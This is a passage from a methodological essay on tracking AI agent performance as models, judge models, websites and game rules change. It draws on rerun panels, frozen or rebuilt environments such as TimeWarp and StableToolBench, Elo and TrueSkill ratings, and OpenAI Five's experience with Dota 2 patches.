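A reference agent is only useful while it stays available and unchanged, and vendors don't promise either for long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version name is dated 29 September 2025, stopped working on Anthropic's own API 14 months later, on 30 November 2026. The page acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but still offers on request.

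The interface around a model can change too. Anthropic's newest API version, from October 2026, rejects requests that set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. An old scaffold that sets it would fail every task after moving to that version, and the scores would look as if the website had changed drastically.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows that few of the hosted models in a study may still be available a year later. In September 2025, Facchini tested four models for bias in deciding whether to invest in start-ups. By September 2026, vendors had retired two of them and withdrawn another from the service Facchini was using. The fourth was still available under the same name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. The vendors' notice periods ranged from nothing to six months.

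Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this only if testers run them on their own machines. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in hosted models, 34 affected open-weight models that other companies were serving. A reference agent should therefore consist of stored weights, a stored scaffold and fixed settings. A team that has to use a hosted model can run the old reference alongside its replacement during the notice period, so that the two series overlap.

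Even a perfectly preserved agent can give misleading results if a redesign breaks one of its habits, such as looking for the basket icon in the top right corner. Adding the full drop in its score to the new agent's score then gives the new agent too much credit. Patches affect game players unevenly for similar reasons, and testers can use rebuilt sites such as those in *TimeWarp* to look for the same pattern in web agents.

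Keeping an agent unchanged may itself make it more likely to fail. Liu and colleagues had to run 43 dictionary tasks separately because the browser identity they used for the other tasks triggered the dictionary site's bot defences. An agent kept with its original browser may look increasingly suspicious to such defences as the browser ages, while agents with up-to-date browsers get through.

### When the judge changes

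Developers replace judge models as often as any others, and a newer judge isn't reliably stricter, more lenient or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same set of machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy.

If a new judge changes only the average score, testers can convert old scores to new ones with a formula. This was mostly true of Qwen 3.6, which scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. If the new judge ranks the items differently, no formula will work, because two proposals with the same old score can get different new ones. Testers then have to regrade everything with the new judge. In the worst case, the new judge doesn't distinguish good from bad, and testers shouldn't use it. Mistral Small 3.2 gave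 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific justification for each, so a quick look at its comments would not have revealed the problem. When grading code reviews, the same model still distinguished good from bad.

Zhang and Yang's check for these problems uses about 200 judge calls on items from the benchmark's own field. It tests, in order, whether scores cluster at one value, whether the items' ranking changes more than it does when one judge grades them twice, and whether the average score shifts. For agents graded pass or fail, the equivalent is to regrade a sample of saved runs and count separately the passes that become fails and the fails that become passes, since these can cancel out in the total.

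Taking several votes from one judge won't solve this. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that going from one vote to five raised a small judge's accuracy on a difficult dataset only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because its votes nearly always shared the same errors.

A hosted judge can also change without an announcement. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitors for this with a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the product under test can't affect these items, so if the judge's grades move away from the human grades, the judge has changed. A second monitor tracks the product's own scores. If both monitors raise an alarm, and the fixed-item alarm comes first or within a set period after the other, Li attributes the alarms to a change in the judge.

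The rule correctly identified a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 trials. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also affected the main scores, the rule was right in 110 of 120 trials. Li's monitors accumulate evidence in a way that lets them check after every item without extra false alarms. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on the most recent items, raised a false alarm in 75% of the series where nothing had changed.

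An unchanged judge can also become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge's grades may stop matching people's grades simply because the judge is used on new kinds of cases. For example, testers may have checked a judge only on clumsy agents from 2024, none of which completed a purchase through an unexpected route. Regrading the old runs would not reveal the problem, because the results would be the same as before, so people also need to grade a sample of each new agent's runs.

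### A panel of open-weight agents

A panel of several reference agents reduces the risk that one of them is brittle. If the agents differ in strength, it also provides evidence about which scale to use. Here is an invented panel for the second example, in which the new agent scores 80% in July:

| Reference agent | January | July | Points lost | Fall in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 9% | 11 | 0.93 |
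| Medium | 40% | 20% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Strong | 70% | 47% | 23 | 0.97 |

One agent lost twice as many percentage points as the other, but their scores fell by nearly the same amount in logits. This favours the logit estimate of 91% over the estimate of 100% from percentages. With 300 tasks run once each, the 12-point difference between the weak and strong agents' losses is about two and a half standard errors, so even a change this large gives only moderately strong evidence about which scale to use.

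Suppose a fourth agent had fallen from 50% to 15%, or 1.73 logits. If it were the only reference, the new agent's estimated score on January's site would be 96%. In the panel, its fall stands out from the others, and the median of the four falls still gives 91%. The number of agents or tasks needed for a reliable link depends on how much their losses vary.

Even with the panel, testers have to assume that the pattern continues beyond the range they observed, because the new agent's 80% in July is far above the strongest reference's score. They should add stronger reference agents as these appear, while the older ones still run. The reference agents should also use different scaffolds, because four models in one scaffold may all fail when a single button moves.

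Several open-weight models are suitable for reruns. On the 934 artificial-website tasks in *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Omni-30B completed 12.7%, Qwen3-VL-235B 48.3%, GLM-4.7 50.2% and Kimi-K2.5 66.4%. The best choice depends on the benchmark, because the score of an agent that fails almost every task can't fall much further. Liu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, without extra training, scored 51.1% on WebVoyager but only 23.3% on WebTailBench, a set of harder live-web tasks.

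The cost of rerunning agents is moderate for an organisation and high for a single researcher. Five agents running 300 tasks three times each make 4,500 runs per round. One of the cheaper agents that Huang and colleagues tested cost $0.10 per task at list prices and took about three minutes. At that rate, a round would cost $450 and take about 14 hours with 16 runs at a time, the number Liu and colleagues use. At the price of GPT-6 Sol with high effort, $0.87 per task, a round would cost about $3,900. Self-hosted models have hardware costs instead, and graders cost extra. Running many copies at once may also trigger the rate limits and bot checks that the team is trying to measure.

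The team has to pay for the January round before it knows whether the site will change. If it skips that round, more testing in July won't replace it.

### Running every agent in one time window

Many teams avoid these difficulties by testing all their agents at about the same time. Liu and colleagues did so because scores on live sites can drift, and they ran each of their six models three times on every task. This is the right design for choosing between agents. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of models needs fixed, replayable or matched conditions, and testing in the same period at least roughly matches the conditions. Mixing the agents' runs within that period, so that an outage affects all of them, is safer than testing one agent on Monday and the next on Friday.

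But running the agents during the same window in July measures only the current-environment gain. That result applies only to July's conditions, and the lead could be larger or smaller by December.

Testers also can't avoid this problem by adding up gains from successive windows. Suppose that agent B beats agent A by 10 points in January, and agent C beats agent B by 12 points in July. The sum of 22 points is C's lead over A in January only if C would also have beaten B by 12 points then. This is the parallel-trends assumption again, with B as the only reference agent. Linking ten such windows on a leaderboard requires the assumption nine times, and if each new site suits the newest agents, the errors all go in the same direction.

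## Testing agents on frozen or rebuilt environments

If the testers in the January and July example had kept a working copy of January's shopping site, they could run July's agent on it and observe the missing score. There are several ways to keep or recreate an old environment, which run roughly from real pages to reconstructions:

| Method | What stays fixed | Comparison it supplies |
|---|---|---|
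| Recorded pages | The content of pages that someone saved on a given date | Old and new agents reading the same evidence |
| Self-hosted copy | A site's pages, data and functions, on the testers' own server | A new agent on the site as it was when the testers copied it |
| Simulated API | A tool's documented behaviour, plus any stored responses | A new agent on tools that no longer work |
| Rebuilt historical versions | Tasks and data, while the interface varies | One agent on interfaces from different years |

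### Recorded pages

Recordings keep real content, but an agent can only visit what someone saved. Mind2Web uses saved pages, and *WebRetriever* (2026) notes that such tests struggle to capture how agents explore a site or cope with change. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old pages, is much larger, but *TimeWarp* points out that an agent still gets an error when it tries to reach a page nobody archived, and that the archive limits how many requests a user can send.

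Recordings work better for research tasks, in which agents mostly search and read. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 89 such tasks and a large stored set of web pages called RetroSearch. Agents using RetroSearch did about as well as agents on the live web. The updated benchmark also runs on a frozen snapshot, but according to *a guide for llm assisted web research*, it leaves out commercial tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which the team had tested earlier. Testers can freeze the web only for agents whose searches they control. FutureSearch, the organisation behind the benchmark, now also uses a frozen set of pages for 2,386 forecasting questions about events that have already happened. For these questions, freezing the web can also keep out later pages that report the outcome.

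Zhu and colleagues found much larger differences when they ran the same models in one scaffold on the live web and on stored pages:

| Task type | Model | Live web | Stored pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 34.5 |
| Web search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 7.5 |
| Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 7.0 |
| Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 37.7 |

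On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and advertisements used up the models' token budgets. But Zhu's team had built the stored set from the benchmarks' reference sources and checked it by hand, so it also contained less irrelevant material. They warn against treating the gap as an estimate of the effect of the web's volatility. RetroSearch's larger collection may be one reason Bosse's team saw little difference.

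For measuring trends, the size of the gap between live and stored pages matters less than how much it varies between models. GPT-4o-mini led Llama-3.1-70B by 4 points on the live web and by 35 on stored pages. Converting the scores to logits doesn't make the gap even, because two of the models gained 0.3 to 0.4 logits and the other two gained about 1.5.

### Copies on the testers' own servers

A self-hosted copy is a working site where an agent can search, fill in forms and place orders, and testers can restore the original data after every run. But few companies would hand over the software behind their sites, so testers usually have to build an imitation. Copies can also take up a lot of storage. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB.

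Automated methods have made imitations easier to produce in large numbers. The newer collection in *WebAnything* (2026) has 6,812 tasks on offline copies of 229 sites. Yuan and colleagues instead used AI agents to generate new websites, each a set of files that opens in a browser without any outside service. Another AI agent then tried to follow the intended solution to each of the 1,260 tasks, and 934 tasks passed. A team could use the generated sites to compare agents from different years, but not to find out what July's agent would have scored on a real shopping site as it was in January, because they don't reproduce a real site on a particular date.

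### Simulated APIs

Testers can't copy an API's server from the outside, but they can store its past responses or imitate new ones. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, did both for ToolBench, which relied on thousands of real APIs. They began by having GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs to see which still worked:

| Result | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 7,311 | 44.4% |
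| ToolBench's own software mishandled the API's documentation | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection, including timeouts and rate limits | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Parameters had changed | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other errors | 248 | 1.5% |

The failures total 55.6% of calls, the same figure Mo and colleagues cite as the share of ToolBench's APIs that were no longer available. But nearly half of the failures came from the benchmark's own software, which Guo's team repaired. About 30% of all calls failed for other reasons, and some of those failures may have been temporary.

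Scores had fallen too, but unevenly. ToolLLaMA v2, using a search method that lets it backtrack, dropped from the published 57.0% to 34.0% on one group of tasks. GPT-3.5 with the same method went from 54.5% to 53.2%. Missing APIs could have caused the drops, but so could the judge, which was unreliable. Three repeats of the GPT-3.5 test gave 46.5%, 50.5% and 55.0%. The judge also decided whether each task was solvable, and automatically passed the agent on any task it called unsolvable. Across six gradings of the same 200 tasks, it called between 116 and 168 solvable. Guo's team replaced the judge with GPT-4 Turbo and kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of three models had found solvable.

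They then put a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. It handles each call in this order:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same call, with the same tool and arguments.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo reads the API's documentation and up to five real responses from the past, and writes a plausible response.

The server saves the new response, so a later agent that makes the same call gets the same answer. To test this design, Guo's team switched off half of the working tools. GPT-4 with the backtracking method scored 69.7% before and 69.9% after. Without the virtual server, switching off tools had lowered scores considerably.

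A simulated response only has to be plausible. If a task asks for today's weather, any reasonable temperature will do. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent chooses and calls tools sensibly, but not whether a user would get a true answer. A human reviewer judged 90% of 50 simulated responses to be reasonable.

The cache covered about 97% of calls by agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, but only 76% to 91% of calls by newer models. Newer agents therefore depend more on the real APIs and the simulator, so they face a somewhat different environment. The simulator is a hosted model that can also change. Running it on another version of GPT-4 Turbo, or at another temperature, changed agents' scores by up to 4 points.

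More recent benchmarks rely less on invented responses. Mo and colleagues packaged the real code of their tools, and Zhu and colleagues' framework can replace live search with stored pages. Neither approach can bring back a commercial API that has shut down.

### Rebuilt historical versions

*TimeWarp* uses three sites: an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on the BBC's, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Each site has six interface versions. Versions 1 to 5 follow web design from around 2000 to the present, and version 6 is a plain interface for comparison. The early encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. The modern news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the modern shop shows pop-up advertisements.

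The benchmark tests each of its 231 goals, such as finding a fact or ordering a product, on all six versions, for a total of 1,386 tasks. The goals and the underlying data stay the same, so apart from chance, any difference in scores between versions comes from the interface and the way the site works. The benchmark grades all but two of the goals by fixed rules, which removes most of the risk that grading standards will change over time.

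The developers kept 103 goals out of training and ran each agent on them three times per version. Some agents read a text outline of the page, while others saw screenshots with labels on the buttons and links. These are the success rates in percent:

| Agent | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page text | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
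| Qwen-3 4B, page text, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

Qwen-3 VL 8B's scores ranged over almost 19 points when it worked from screenshots but only 8 points when it read the page's text. The model and goals were the same, so its sensitivity to a redesign depended heavily on how the scaffold presented the page. A low success rate doesn't explain the wide range, because Gemma-3 12B with labelled screenshots had nearly the same average (11.0%, against Qwen's 11.9%) but its scores ranged over only 7 points.

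Training on version 1 made Qwen-3 4B much more sensitive to redesigns. The trained model scored 23.0% on version 1, close to the untrained model's 22.0%, but only 9.7% on version 5, where the untrained model scored 18.8%. The variation in the untrained model's scores is small enough that it could be due to chance. Training on five versions gave higher and steadier scores, even on version 6, which the model had not seen. But that model also had about five times as many training examples, so the variety of versions may not explain all of the improvement.

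These results also show how difference-in-differences can go wrong with only one reference agent. Suppose testers had used the model trained on version 1 to estimate the untrained model's score there. The reference lost 13.3 points between versions 1 and 5. Adding those points to the untrained model's 18.8% on version 5 would give an estimate of 32.1%, but its observed score on version 1 was 22.0%. Doing the calculation in logits would give an even worse estimate of 39%.

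A human baseline would not have revealed any of this, since people scored 97.1% on every version. Their scores were the same partly because of how the study was designed. Participants first tried each goal on one randomly chosen version, then repeated on all six only the goals they had failed and some harder ones. Even if they had repeated every goal, a success rate so close to 100% would have left little room for differences. The time or number of clicks people need would probably be a more sensitive measure.

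The developers also report a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent completes on at least one version and fails on at least one other. It was 75% for the untrained Qwen-3 4B, and they attribute such flips to differences between the versions. But an agent with a 20% chance of success on every goal would have a flip rate of 74% if it tried each goal once on six identical versions. Real goals differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure. Repeated runs on a single version would show how many flips come from chance.

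All the tested agents used small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, partly because the developers needed access to the weights for training. Larger models may cope better with redesigns. The old versions of the sites are also approximations. For example, the Wayback Machine had no copy of an individual Wikipedia article page from 2001, so the developers extrapolated its design from the home page. Building six versions of a site took about six times the resources of building one, which is why there are only three sites.

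### What frozen environments leave out

A frozen site gradually becomes less like the web people use. A team that tested only on version 1 would have judged the untrained Qwen-3 4B and the model trained on version 1 equally good, although one succeeded twice as often on the modern version.

Developers can also train on a frozen site. In *TimeWarp*, training on all six versions raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 0.7% to 27.0% on goals it had not seen. Some of that gain may carry over to other sites, but a forecaster couldn't tell how much from the two scores alone. Testers can reduce the risk of such training by keeping the copy private.

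Most copies of websites leave out CAPTCHAs, pop-ups and broken connections. Yuan and colleagues argue that testing on such clean sites consistently makes agents look more robust than they are. The sites they generated include pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. When Kara and colleagues added simulated network errors to existing benchmarks, one agent's success rate fell from 12.4% to 3.7% on WebArena and from 42% to 2% on WebVoyager. These figures don't show how often such errors occur on the real web.

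Leaving out such problems can also hide differences between agents. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on ten artificial sites and then disturbed the sites in six ways. On the clean sites, GPT-5.2 passed 55.5% of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 55.0%. With distorted layouts, GPT-5.2 led by 49.1% to 41.6%. When the sites required double clicks and displayed instructions saying so, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 39.0% to 29.0%. With only 149 tasks, part of these gaps may be due to chance. People passed every checkpoint under all conditions, so their success rate did not show that pop-ups raised the average number of steps they needed from 7.0 to 9.7.

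Frozen environments also leave out timing, because the page usually doesn't change until the agent acts. In one test in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a notification disappeared after 4 seconds. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B always succeeded when the interface paused for it and always failed when the interface kept running. The agent had identified the right target but took 5.3 seconds to respond.

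### Running the same agents on frozen and live versions

Testers can make up for some of these weaknesses by running the same agents on a frozen copy and on the live site at regular intervals, and tracking the difference:

gap(agent, date) = live score(agent, date) − frozen score(agent)

Suppose the team in the January and July example had made a copy of the site in January. The copy has no bot checks, so the old agent scores 44% on it, compared with 40% on the live site. In July, the team runs both agents on the copy and on the live site:

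| | Live site, January | Live site, July | Copy of January's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 40% | 28% | 44% |
| **New agent** | never observed | 55% | 82% |

In January, when the copy and the live site were supposed to match, the old agent scored 4 points lower on the live site than on the copy, so the copy was slightly too easy. By July this gap had grown to 16 points, because the old agent's score had fallen 12 points on the live site and hadn't changed on the copy.

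If the copy is also 4 points too easy for the new agent, that agent's missing score on the original environment is 82 − 4 = 78%, and the gain there is 38 points. The gain on the current environment is still 27 points. The 78% estimate is much closer to 79%, the score if 30% of the site's tasks had become impossible, than to 67%, the score if both agents had lost the same number of points.

The estimate now depends on the copy raising both agents' scores by the same amount. The team can't check this for an agent that didn't exist in January, but it can run several different agents on both the copy and the live site on the day it makes the copy. If the gaps between the agents' copy and live scores vary as much as those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the team shouldn't subtract 4 points from every score. It would then need to find out what the copy left out.

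With 100 tasks run once each, and the runs treated as independent, the 78% has a standard error of about 8 points. The team can reduce this by repeating the runs on the copy at any time, but it can't repeat January's live run, which by itself contributes a standard error of 4.9 points.

The team should run the old agent on the copy again in July, even though its score there shouldn't have changed. If the score has fallen on the live site but not on the copy, the site has probably changed. If it has fallen on both, the team should check the agent's model, its scaffold and the judge. If successive new agents keep improving on the copy but not on the live site, their developers may have trained on the copy, or the live site may be getting harder as fast as agents improve.

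Gains and losses can also cancel out in frozen or rebuilt environments, so the team should compare results task by task. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B attempted the same 200 tasks from the same starting states in two ways, neither of which used the live web. It completed 83 tasks one way and 82 the other, but the outcome differed on 53 tasks.

The live runs also need good records. *WebFovea* (2026) describes tests on 100 live tasks, 13 of which had reference answers that no longer matched the site or used a different definition. The testers also could not reach 16 sites from their network. The paper recommends storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence, which would help a team tell an outdated answer from a real failure by the agent.

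In July, the team should also copy July's site and run both agents on the copy straight away. It can then test December's agent on both copies and on the live site, and see whether the size of the improvement depends on the version of the site.

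## Rating game agents when the rules and the opponents change

In a competitive game, the opponents are part of the environment, so testers can reproduce last year's win rate only if they have kept last year's opponents as well as last year's version of the game. Win rates are also hard to compare between agents that played different opponents, a problem that rating systems address by estimating each player's strength from who beat whom.

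### Elo and TrueSkill

The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo developed, gives each player a single number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the 400 from a convention that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After a game with actual score S_A, the rating changes to

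new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

The constant K determines how far one result can move a rating. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1500 and K is 20. A's expected score is 0.64. If A loses, A drops by 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points to 1587.2, and B rises by the same amount to 1512.8. If A wins, A gains only 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points, because a win is closer to the expected score than a loss is.

An Elo difference is a logit in different units, and 100 Elo points equal about 0.58 logits. Elo ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games, as *SciArena* (2025) points out. When agents don't change, testers often remove this dependence by fitting the same win formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, to all the games at once.

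Elo assumes that skill stays the same between games and doesn't track how certain a rating is, according to *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025). Microsoft's TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a bell curve, with mean μ as the estimate and width σ as the uncertainty. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), which uses TrueSkill to rank language models, starts every model at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. A surprising result changes a newcomer's rating more than a veteran's, because the newcomer's σ is larger. TrueSkill can also rate individuals from team games and from games with more than two sides. An optional setting, τ, adds a little uncertainty before each game so that the rating can follow changes in a player's skill.

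### Why an unchanged agent's rating can move

Both systems predict results from differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating doesn't change any prediction, so the data can't determine where the scale starts.

Suppose a pool contains only two agents, both rated 1500. One stays the same while the other improves until it wins 64% of their games, which corresponds to a 100-point lead. Each Elo update adds to one agent's rating the points it subtracts from the other's, so the ratings settle near 1450 and 1550. The unchanged agent appears to have become 50 points worse, and the other appears to have improved by only 50 points instead of 100. The ratings would move the same way if neither agent had become more skilled in general but one had adapted better to a game patch.

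Ratings can also shift when players leave. If a beginner joins at 1500, loses 100 points and quits, those points stay with the remaining players, so their average rating rises even though nobody has improved.

### OpenAI Five's ten months of changing rules

The agent OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 mainly by playing against itself, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how the team kept training it while its code and the game changed. Restarting after every change would have taken too long, so the team performed more than twenty "surgeries" to adapt the trained network. For example, when they added an input, they set its weights to zero, so the network at first chose the same actions as before. It then learned to use the input through further training.

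An agent can play the same way as before and still do badly under new rules. Where possible, the OpenAI Five team phased in a change by slowly raising the share of training games that included it from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, the team went back and raised the share more slowly. New versions of Dota 2 often needed less care, because the old agent played them well enough to adapt. The team moved to version 7.21d eight days before OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019.

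The match used a restricted game with 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters. OpenAI had removed one character, Lich, because version 7.20 changed his abilities significantly. Much like dropping a broken task from a web benchmark, this kept the test running but left out a part of the game that had changed.

In August 2018, OpenAI also changed the rule for couriers, the units that bring items to a player's character. In a public match on 5 August, each character had its own courier, which enemies could not kill. The couriers constantly delivered healing items, so OpenAI Five learned to keep attacking when a team would normally retreat. For The International, the annual world championship, OpenAI adopted the ordinary Dota 2 rule, which gave each team one courier that enemies could kill. OpenAI Five had trained with that rule for less than a week.

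OpenAI Five had won two of three games on 5 August, and it lost both games at The International. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the company had expected the new courier rule to lower performance temporarily but did not think it caused the losses. The results can't show whether it did, because the opponents were also much stronger, a third party chose the characters, and the game had moved from version 7.16 to 7.19. The choice of characters alone can decide a game. Before the second game on 5 August, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 76.2%. Before the third, for which the audience had deliberately given it a poor line-up, OpenAI reports an estimate of 2.9%. To isolate the effect of the courier rule, the team could have run the agent against the same opponents and line-ups under both rules.

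### Stored opponents and the Rerun experiment

To track progress between public matches, Berner and colleagues used TrueSkill with a pool of 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. They set the rating of an agent that acts at random to 0. On this scale, a hand-written program was rated about 105 and the version that beat OG was rated 254. An agent rated 8.3 points above its opponent would win roughly 80% of games. Each tested version played 750 games against references within 10 points of its own rating. Only the tested version's rating changed, which kept the scale from shifting as new agents joined.

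Because the game kept changing, the team upgraded the old agents' code so that they could play the newest version, but agents that had trained on that version had an advantage. Berner and colleagues call the result "metric inflation". Their published progress curve rates every agent on version 7.21d and steepens around the time the team moved to version 7.20 and let the agent decide when to pay to revive a dead character. They believe that the older agents' unfamiliarity with the new game contributed to the steepening, so a forecaster should not attribute all of it to faster learning.

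Surgery also produced a weaker agent than training from scratch did. After the OG match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. Training took two months and about 20% of the original computing resources. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had beaten the world champions, giving it a lead of at least 676 Elo points. But Rerun also benefited from settings the team had worked out during the first ten months and avoided many failed experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how much the changes in the game held OpenAI Five back.

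The two agents' games validly measure the current-environment gain, since both agents played the final version. OpenAI also reports that the April 2019 agent beat the August 2018 agent 99.9% of the time. This is also a real lead, of about 1,200 Elo points, but part of it probably comes from rules that the older agent had never trained on. Neither result measures the original-environment gain, which would have required running the April agent on the August version of the game.

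OpenAI Five's matches against people don't provide a reliable comparison across game versions, because the opponents changed nearly every time. One team, SG Esports, played it on versions 7.19 and 7.20 on the same day in January 2019 and lost two games on each. Because there were only four games and OpenAI Five won them all, the results can't show whether the version mattered.

### Four corrections

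The simplest correction is to keep old agents in the pool, so each new agent plays opponents of known strength under the current rules. But if testers fit one set of ratings to games from before and after a patch, they assume the patch did not change the old agents' relative strengths.

Researchers can check this assumption by replaying matches among the old agents after each patch. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so 100 games per pair would take 4,500 games. Each pair's win rate would still have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the replay would reliably reveal only large changes. Like any comparison between agents, replaying matches also can't detect a patch that weakens them all equally.

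Testers can instead fit separate ratings for each version of the game. This avoids mixing results from different rules, but each rating is based on fewer games, and each version has its own zero point. Testers can therefore say that agent A led agent B by 80 points before a patch and by 120 after it, but not whether A got stronger or B got weaker.

A fourth method lets each player's skill vary over time. The Glicko system, for instance, becomes less certain about a player who has not played recently. This suits people, who practise and forget. For an agent with fixed weights and a fixed scaffold, any drift must come from the rules or the opponents. Testers could keep its skill constant and estimate the patch's effect separately:

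logit of A beating B = (skill of A + patch effect on A) − (skill of B + patch effect on B)

They would have to set the average patch effect to zero, because game results contain no information about it.

When a patch favours one style of play, a new agent's rating depends on how testers fix the reference agents' ratings, and the game results can't determine which rating is right. Suppose an aggressive agent and a cautious agent are both rated 1500. After a patch that helps aggressive play, the aggressive agent wins 64% of the games between them, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. A new agent then beats the aggressive one 64% of the time and the cautious one 76% of the time. If testers keep the aggressive agent at 1500, the new agent's rating is 1600. If they keep the cautious agent at 1500, it is 1700, and if they hold the average of the two at 1500, it is 1650.

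Ratings can mispredict results even without a patch when strategies beat one another in a cycle. Suppose Rush beats Economy, Economy beats Defence and Defence beats Rush, each 80% of the time. With one agent of each type, all three get the same rating. If two more copies of the Economy agent are added and every agent plays every other equally often, Rush rises to 87 points above Economy and Defence falls to 87 below it. The ratings then predict that Rush will beat Defence 73% of the time, although it wins only 20% of those games.

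| Correction | With strategies in a cycle | With a patch that favours one style |
|---|---|---|
| Keep old agents in the pool | Ratings depend on how many agents of each style remain | The new agent's rating depends on which old agents fix the scale |
| Replay matches among old agents | Results for each pair reveal the cycle, but the ratings hide it | The replay reveals the changed lead, not who gained or lost |
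| Fit each version separately | The cycle distorts every fit | Leads are correct for each version, but the scales remain unconnected |
| Let skill vary over time | A new mix of opponents can look like a change in skill | The patch can look like a change in skill unless it has its own term |

Publishing the results for each pair would reveal the cycle. Testers can also give each style equal weight, however many copies of it enter. In the example, every agent then scores 50%. When the strategies are less clear-cut, testers can use game theory to set the weights, by finding a mix of opponents against which no agent in the pool scores above 50%. During training, OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions of itself, partly to avoid forgetting how to beat older strategies.

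### Adaptation speed

Testers should report an agent's score just after a patch separately from its score after retraining. The first shows how well the existing agent copes with the new rules. The second also depends on how much training its developers gave it.

Neither score shows how long the recovery took. Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games against a fixed set of opponents, drops to 40% after a patch and recovers steadily to 60%. If patches arrive every two weeks and recovery takes two days, the agent averages 58.6% over the cycle. If recovery takes ten days, it averages 52.9%. A leaderboard that tests agents at the end of each cycle would record 60% in both cases. The opponents must stay fixed, because the agent's recovery might not show in its win rate if they were adapting too.

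The comparison also depends on the unit of time. OpenAI reports that OpenAI Five played an average of 250 simulated years of Dota 2 per day. At that rate, its eight days with version 7.21d amounted to about 2,000 years of play. It adapted quickly in calendar time but needed far more games than any human team could play. Reports of adaptation speed should therefore include the days, games, computing and engineering work involved, as well as the level the agent finally reached. The final level matters because Rerun showed that an agent can recover after every change and still remain far below what is possible.

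A language model can also adapt during a match, without retraining, by using what it has already seen. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) test for this in poker, using a platform of the same name, run by Google's data-science site Kaggle, where language models play one another. Each poker match lasts 100 hands, and the models see the full history, including the opponent's cards after every hand. To reduce the effect of luck, the platform deals each sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time. A model's total winnings still combine its initial skill with what it learns about its opponent. Comparing early and late hands against an opponent with a fixed strategy would separate the two.

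### Rating language models that play games

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of ten models play 40 games of chess and set the weakest model's rating to 0. They also tested the models against several levels of Stockfish, a chess program, to connect the ratings to an outside scale. An unchanged program playing a game with fixed rules is an unusually stable reference agent, but the connection is less reliable for models weaker or stronger than all of its calibrated levels.

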